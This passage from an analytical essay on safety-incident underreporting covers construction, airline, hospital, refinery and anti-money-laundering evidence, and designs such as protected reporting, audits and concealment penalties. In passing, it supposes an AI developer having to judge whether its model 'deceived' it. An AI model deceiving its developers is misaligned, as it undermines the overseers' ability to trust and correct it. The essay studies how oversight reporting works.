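Only one of the three studies often cited as support for treating any low count as a warning is mainly about reporting.

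Saloniemi and Oksanen's *Accidents and fatal accidents* (1998) compared yearly accident and death rates in Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991. Years with fewer recorded accidents tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of −0.82, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. But fifteen yearly figures for one industry are weak evidence of what caused the pattern. The same correlation could appear without anyone hiding an injury if better equipment reduced accidents while a building boom brought inexperienced workers into the most dangerous jobs.

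Widespread non-reporting is also unlikely in Finland. Its insurance system comprehensively records occupational accidents, which is rare internationally, according to Construction Industry RT's *In a coffee table discussion, Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie* (2024). Injured workers who want compensation have a reason to report. If the system worked as well in the 1980s, the Finnish result may reflect differences between minor and fatal accidents more than non-reporting. A later British study of builders with "zero harm" policies has even weaker evidence because it found only four deaths, as Neucom, a critic of the study, points out.

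In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Barnett and Wang looked for a similar relationship among large American airlines. They measured risk as the chance that a passenger will die on a randomly chosen flight. To calculate it, they added up the fraction of passengers killed in each crash and divided the total by the number of flights. For the long-established national airlines from 1987 to 1996, the total was 6.63 over 44.7 million flights, a risk of about one in 6.7 million.

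They then compared each major airline's risk with its rate of non-fatal events between January 1990 and March 1996:

| Non-fatal events | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more recorded incidents and accidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. Underreporting is a poor explanation for this negative correlation. Airlines can leave minor incidents out of the record much more easily than serious accidents, so underreporting should make the correlation strongest for incidents, but it was weakest for them.

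Chance is a more plausible explanation, because fatal crashes are rare. The long-established airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in ten years. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to reach about −0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The study is therefore no evidence that an airline with many incidents is more dangerous, and only very weak evidence that it is safer.

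Barnett and Wang also note that reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell by two thirds. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, and crashes becoming more survivable could explain part of the fall.

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, came closer to measuring how often staff fail to report errors. She expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 also returned a questionnaire about their units.

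The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, with more in units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly. The correlation was 0.74 overall, 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, and a statistically insignificant 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts. Unpreventable drug reactions had no link with the questionnaire results, though one would expect a link if well-led units merely had sicker patients.

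A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. But the study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from those investigators detected. Her results support the view that open units report more errors, but don't show that they make fewer.

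A low count is a reason to check how the organisation collects its reports, but it is not a reliable sign of danger. A regulator who treated it as one would punish places that really had become safer. Nursing homes with low published fall rates, for example, probably did have somewhat fewer falls.

### Texas City: a measure that missed the hazard

An honest injury count can still mislead people about the main danger. On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Staff had overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack. Eight months earlier, the refinery had reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

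That rate may have been quite accurate. Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. BP also counted leaks and other unplanned releases from its equipment, and these rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. But injury rates influenced decisions much more. BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City, then decided against it because injury rates had improved. Managers raised bonuses at the site even though three people had died there in 2004.

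An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high and paid less attention to rare catastrophes, CBS News reported, citing the Chemical Safety Board's findings.

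People at Texas City were suppressing reports as well. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The vent system that failed in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Staff did not enter three of them in any BP database and recorded the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

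The refinery also had data that nobody used. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level gauge. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records, just as nobody played the radar recordings at Dallas.

Asking what complete reporting would have revealed separates the two problems. Managers would have learned nothing more about the tower from reports of every cut and sprain, but reports of every overfilled start-up would have given them years of warnings. Protecting people who report injuries would not have helped with either problem.

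After the explosion, the oil industry adopted a standard for measuring process safety, with four tiers of indicators. The upper two are suitable for publication, and the lower two are for use inside each plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* lists the standard among the main improvements since 2005. The standard covers the hazard that injury rates missed. But if companies or regulators reward low release counts, staff will have the same reason for underreporting releases as they once had for underreporting injuries.

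### Telling deterrence from silence

If a new penalty makes people more careful, minor and serious incidents should both become rarer. But if people start keeping quiet, minor incidents should disappear from the record first, because serious injuries such as a broken leg are hard to hide. The severity ratio can distinguish these effects only if nearly all serious incidents are recorded and the penalty does not prevent minor incidents more than serious ones. The first condition did not hold in American hospitals, which were no better at recording severe harm than temporary harm.

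Small numbers also make the ratio unreliable. A site that expects 30 minor injuries and 10 serious ones a year will often have 7 or 13 serious ones by chance, which gives a ratio of 4.3 or 2.3 instead of the expected 3. Managers who know about the test can also pass it by recording more scratches, if the definition of a minor injury includes them.

An independent count avoids the need to guess the true ratio:

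reporting rate ≈ incidents found in both sources ÷ incidents found in the independent source

For this to work, staff must be as likely to report the incidents that the second source misses as those it finds. Suppose there are 300 conspicuous incidents and 700 obscure ones, and that staff reports and an outside check each independently catch 90% of the conspicuous incidents and 20% of the obscure ones. Each source finds 410 incidents, and 271 appear in both. The formula gives a reporting rate of 66% (271/410), but the true rate is 41% (410/1,000).

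An independent count also can't show why a report is missing. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites an earlier study in which reviewers found 1,000 medication errors for every one that staff had reported, and another in which a computer found 81 cases of harm from drugs for each one reported. Fear alone can't explain gaps that large, because staff can't report errors they didn't notice. Showing whether a penalty reduced errors or only reports of them requires independent counts from both before and after it began. The catheter infection case is so clear because the codes on hospital bills changed while the infection teams' rates did not.

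Automatic detection can supply such a count if the instrument covers the right hazard and nobody changes its settings. Switching on a new alarm immediately raises the recorded total, so the alarm should run for some time before the penalty starts. Even then, people usually decide which alerts count as incidents. At Dallas they made that decision dishonestly, and at Texas City nobody reviewed the readings.

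Random audits can catch dishonest decisions of this kind. In the months investigators examined at Dallas, a quarter of the events filed as pilot deviations were really controller errors, so an auditor checking ten random files would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one. If only 3% of files are wrong, an auditor needs to check about 99 for a 95% chance. However, an audit of files cannot find incidents that were never filed. It can also fail if the organisation audits itself, as American approach facilities and towers did for six months without finding any operational errors.

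The timing of reports can also help show whether teams hid injuries. Network Rail gave awards for 365 days without a reportable injury. If teams hid injuries to protect their record, reports should fall as day 365 approaches and rise again afterwards. A real safety improvement, such as better gloves, would not produce that pattern.

### Six designs and what they change

Each design changes one term in the inequality d < C / (C + K). When the chance of discovery, d, is low enough to satisfy the inequality, a person is better off hiding an incident than reporting it.

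| Design | Effect | Main cost | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | Lowers C | Some careless people escape punishment | Waiting to report until discovery seems likely |
| Independent recipient | Lowers C | Managers may never learn the details | Using the confidential channel to avoid the official one |
| No link to pay or contracts | Lowers C | Less reward for preventing incidents | Informal rankings and pressure |
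| Automatic detection | Raises d | Equipment, false alarms and investigators | Changing thresholds, relabelling alerts, ignoring data |
| Auditors outside the line of command | Raises d | Staff, and less local knowledge | Keeping incidents out of the files |
| Concealment penalty | Raises K | A flood of unimportant reports | Arranging not to know |

### Making reports less costly

Denmark provides the best evidence for protected reporting, because reports of one well-defined event, aircraft flying too close together, roughly tripled under its 2001 law. But the law changed several things at once, and surveys suggest that freedom from punishment is only part of what makes people report. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* compares about 6,000 staff members' views of their hospital with how often they said people reported events. The correlation was 0.12 for a non-punitive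 response to errors (about 1% of the variation in reporting) and 0.38 for feedback about errors (about 14%).

The same people answered both sets of questions, and what staff say about reporting may differ from what they do. Still, the result makes sense, because someone who has reported the same faulty pump three times without seeing a repair has little reason to report it again, even to a kind manager. At Texas City, managers had completed only a third of the actions they had agreed on after investigating process incidents. They also had a "Just Culture" programme, but it evidently did not remove the fear.

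An independent recipient makes a promise of protection easier to believe. NASA's reporting system has lasted for fifty years, and the number of reports in Denmark halved after the regulator had to disclose them. Both facts suggest that it matters who can read a report, but neither separates the effect of an independent recipient from that of secrecy or immunity. But when reports go to an independent recipient, the people who could fix a problem may not hear about it. Managers' official database lacked about half of the events that American controllers reported through ATSAP.

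Removing injury counts from pay and contracts seems to have helped at Network Rail, where the severity ratio in maintenance recovered strongly. The company was also telling staff to report more, so it is hard to say how much the change in incentives contributed. The ratio remained low in projects, where contractors' workers still feared losing their jobs.

Texas City shows a risk of removing safety metrics from bonuses. In 2002 the refinery completed 95% of its process-safety actions on time. By 2004 the figure was 79%, and the manager responsible said it had been falling since BP took the metric out of the bonus formula in 2003. Budget cuts and constant reorganisation may also have contributed. Unlike a bonus for few incidents, which staff can earn by staying silent, a bonus for finished repairs requires someone to have reported the fault. Staff can still tick off repairs they haven't made,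 and consultants found a strong "check the box" habit at the refinery, so someone has to inspect the work.

### Making discovery more likely

The strongest evidence for raising detection (d) is the rise from 2 to 36 recorded errors at Dallas after staff began replaying the radar. Dallas also shows why detection is not enough when local managers classify the results. Equipment can also produce more alerts than people can investigate, which was a concern with the FAA's detection software.

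The best evidence on outside inspection comes from banking. Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering, and they can be fined if they don't. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares how reporting changed at Italian banks inspected in 2012 and 2013 with how it changed at uninspected banks.

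Banks filed more reports after they were inspected, including more of the high-risk reports that investigators value most. The increase came mainly after inspections that led to some action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. Inspections that led to no action seem to have had little effect.

This is better evidence than most of the cases provide, because it includes a comparison group. But the study had too little data to separate the effects of mild and severe actions, so a letter might work as well as a fine. Also, if the authorities chose banks that had been filing unusually few reports, some of those banks might have filed more the next year anyway.

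Auditors need to be independent of the people whose figures they check. The quality manager at Dallas depended on the facility's managers for a good evaluation, and the Washington police had lost their independent review unit years before the dispute over crime figures. Besides adding salary costs, though, independence can leave auditors without local knowledge. An outsider may not know that a certain radar sensor gives odd readings in heavy rain, and will sometimes call an honest judgement an error.

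### Punishing silence

A penalty for concealment works only if people expect hiding an incident to leave them worse off than reporting it. Under the American law on financial controls, executives risked prison, yet companies that had admitted weaknesses were sued more often than those that had kept quiet. Cruise was fined for its omissions, but the fines were small compared with the other costs of the crash. Denmark's law is more convincing because it punishes failure to report and protects people who do report, and because pilots and controllers can reveal incidents that the other failed to report.

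The penalty has no effect on an organisation that avoids finding out about incidents. The Basel Committee's rule for missing data addresses this by requiring a bank that fails to calculate its result for a day to count that day as an excess loss. A safety regulator could treat missing recordings in the same way, but it would have to allow for genuine equipment failures. Otherwise an honest operator with a broken camera would be penalised as heavily as one that hid a crash.

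Concealment penalties can also backfire by making people report too much.

### When reporters cry wolf

A bank that misses a case of money laundering can be fined tens of millions of dollars, but nobody fines it for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this imbalance can make reports useless.

In his model, a bank pays to examine a transfer, sees either a warning sign or none, and decides whether to report it. The government then investigates some transfers. It fines the bank only if it proves laundering that the bank did not report. Even without a warning sign, the bank will report a transfer if

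chance of laundering × chance that the government proves it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering and that the sign is right 90% of the time. The sign appears in 90 of the criminal transfers and 990 of the innocent ones. If a bank reports only the transfers with the sign, it files 1,080 reports, and about 1 in 12 is correct. Among the other 8,920 transfers, 10 are laundering. If a report costs $50 and the government proves 5% of unreported cases, reporting these transfers too is cheaper for the bank once the fine exceeds about $892,000. The bank then reports all 10,000, and the reports no longer help the government choose which transfers to investigate.

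A fine can also be too low. If examining each transfer costs the bank $10, any fine below about $34,000 makes it cheaper not to look. Between the two limits, the bank examines everything and reports only what looks suspicious.

If the government doubles its chance of proving an unreported case, the upper limit halves to $446,000, because each omission becomes riskier for the bank. Takáts therefore argued that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful and the government investigates harder, but the United States raised them after the attacks of September 2001.

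His evidence from those years fits the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Treasury unit that receives the reports complained that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But eight years of national totals cannot rule out other causes, such as prosecutors turning to terrorism cases or charging launderers with other crimes.

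The Italian study is the best evidence that pressure doesn't always lead to useless reports. Gara and colleagues found that inspections increased both low-quality and high-quality reports. This is compatible with useless reporting elsewhere, because Italian banks may have been under too little pressure to make reporting everything worthwhile. Gara and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in which reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where the authorities relied on education, while only the number of reports rose in the United States, where sanctions were harsher.

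A badly chosen reporting rule can produce a flood of reports even without fear of punishment. In 2019 the Netherlands received about 2.46 million reports of unusual transactions, 1.92 million of them because of a single rule about high-risk countries. Kellerman's *FinCEN and the Data Dilemma* reports that only 686 of those, or 1 in 2,800, were related to suspicious activity. The authorities changed the rule, and the number of reports fell sharply.

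The number of reports can become a target. Baer (2017) told Congress on behalf of American banks that examiners graded them partly on how many suspicious-activity reports they filed. That reverses the usual problem, since a bank could improve its grade by reporting more innocent customers. Banks have an interest in lighter rules, but filings by American institutions have kept growing, reaching a record 4.1 million in 2025, almost 8% more than in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British think tank RUSI, cites an analysis of the European Union in which each additional report contributed less to convictions as the total rose.

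How far this applies to safety depends on how easy it is to tell that a reportable event happened. A track worker with a sprained ankle knows that an injury happened, so a concealment penalty should mostly bring in real injuries. An AI developer that has to decide whether a model "deceived" it is closer to the bank's position. If it faced a large fine for missing a reportable event, its lawyers might report every odd output. Clear definitions and periodic reports for minor events would help.

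Takáts proposed lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee makes sense only where there are too many reports. Charging a nurse or a pilot to report a mistake would discourage reporting, just as punishment does.

### The case for keeping penalties

Some people choose to take risks with other people's lives, and it seems wrong to excuse them because they reported the result. If a haulage firm saves money by skipping brake inspections, a brake failure it reports should cost it at least as much as the inspections would have. Shielding such decisions from punishment is unfair to firms that follow the rules and weakens their reason to do so.

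A just culture accepts this argument and excludes recklessness from protection. That exclusion is hard to apply, as the dispute over sleeping controllers under ATSAP showed. Kaplow and Shavell's result offers a partial answer: an authority can penalize reported incidents less and still deter them, provided that the average penalty for hiding an incident is higher. But the authority has to know roughly how likely a hidden incident is to be discovered, and in most of these cases nobody did.

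Whom a scheme protects also matters. Workers at Texas City felt blamed when they got hurt, while people far above them had decided to cut the maintenance budget. A regulator can promise not to punish the operator who reports an overfilled tower and still fine the company for leaving its gauges broken. Penalties are much easier to justify for a company's deliberate choices than for an individual's slip. But a company facing a fine may press its staff to keep quiet, so staff need protection from their employer as well as from the regulator.

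Victims have a different complaint, which is that a rule keeping reports out of court could deprive them of compensation. Someone injured by a machine may need the company's report to prove what happened. NASA's system and the Danish law largely avoid this conflict by excluding accidents, since there is usually no claim for compensation when no one has been hurt.

Another solution is to protect the report but not the facts in it, so a victim could still use recordings, maintenance logs and witnesses. This works well only if such evidence exists outside the company, and AI developers often control all of it. Requiring companies to preserve logs and hand them over after an injury would solve much of this problem, although they might then record less.

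The public also has a good claim to information. Families want to know which nursing home is safest, and secrecy can protect honest nurses but can also hide a bad home's record. But publishing the homes' own fall reports gave families figures that omitted many serious falls. Authorities can instead publish counts from hospital bills and keep individual staff reports confidential. For near misses, which don't generate hospital bills, they can publish descriptions of what happened without names, though this works less well in an industry as small as advanced AI.

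Even complete figures may not support the comparisons people want to make. In Barnett and Wang's data, incident rates did not help passengers identify the airline with the lowest risk of death. The reports were still valuable to engineers and pilots, who could learn from each one without needing to rank the airlines.
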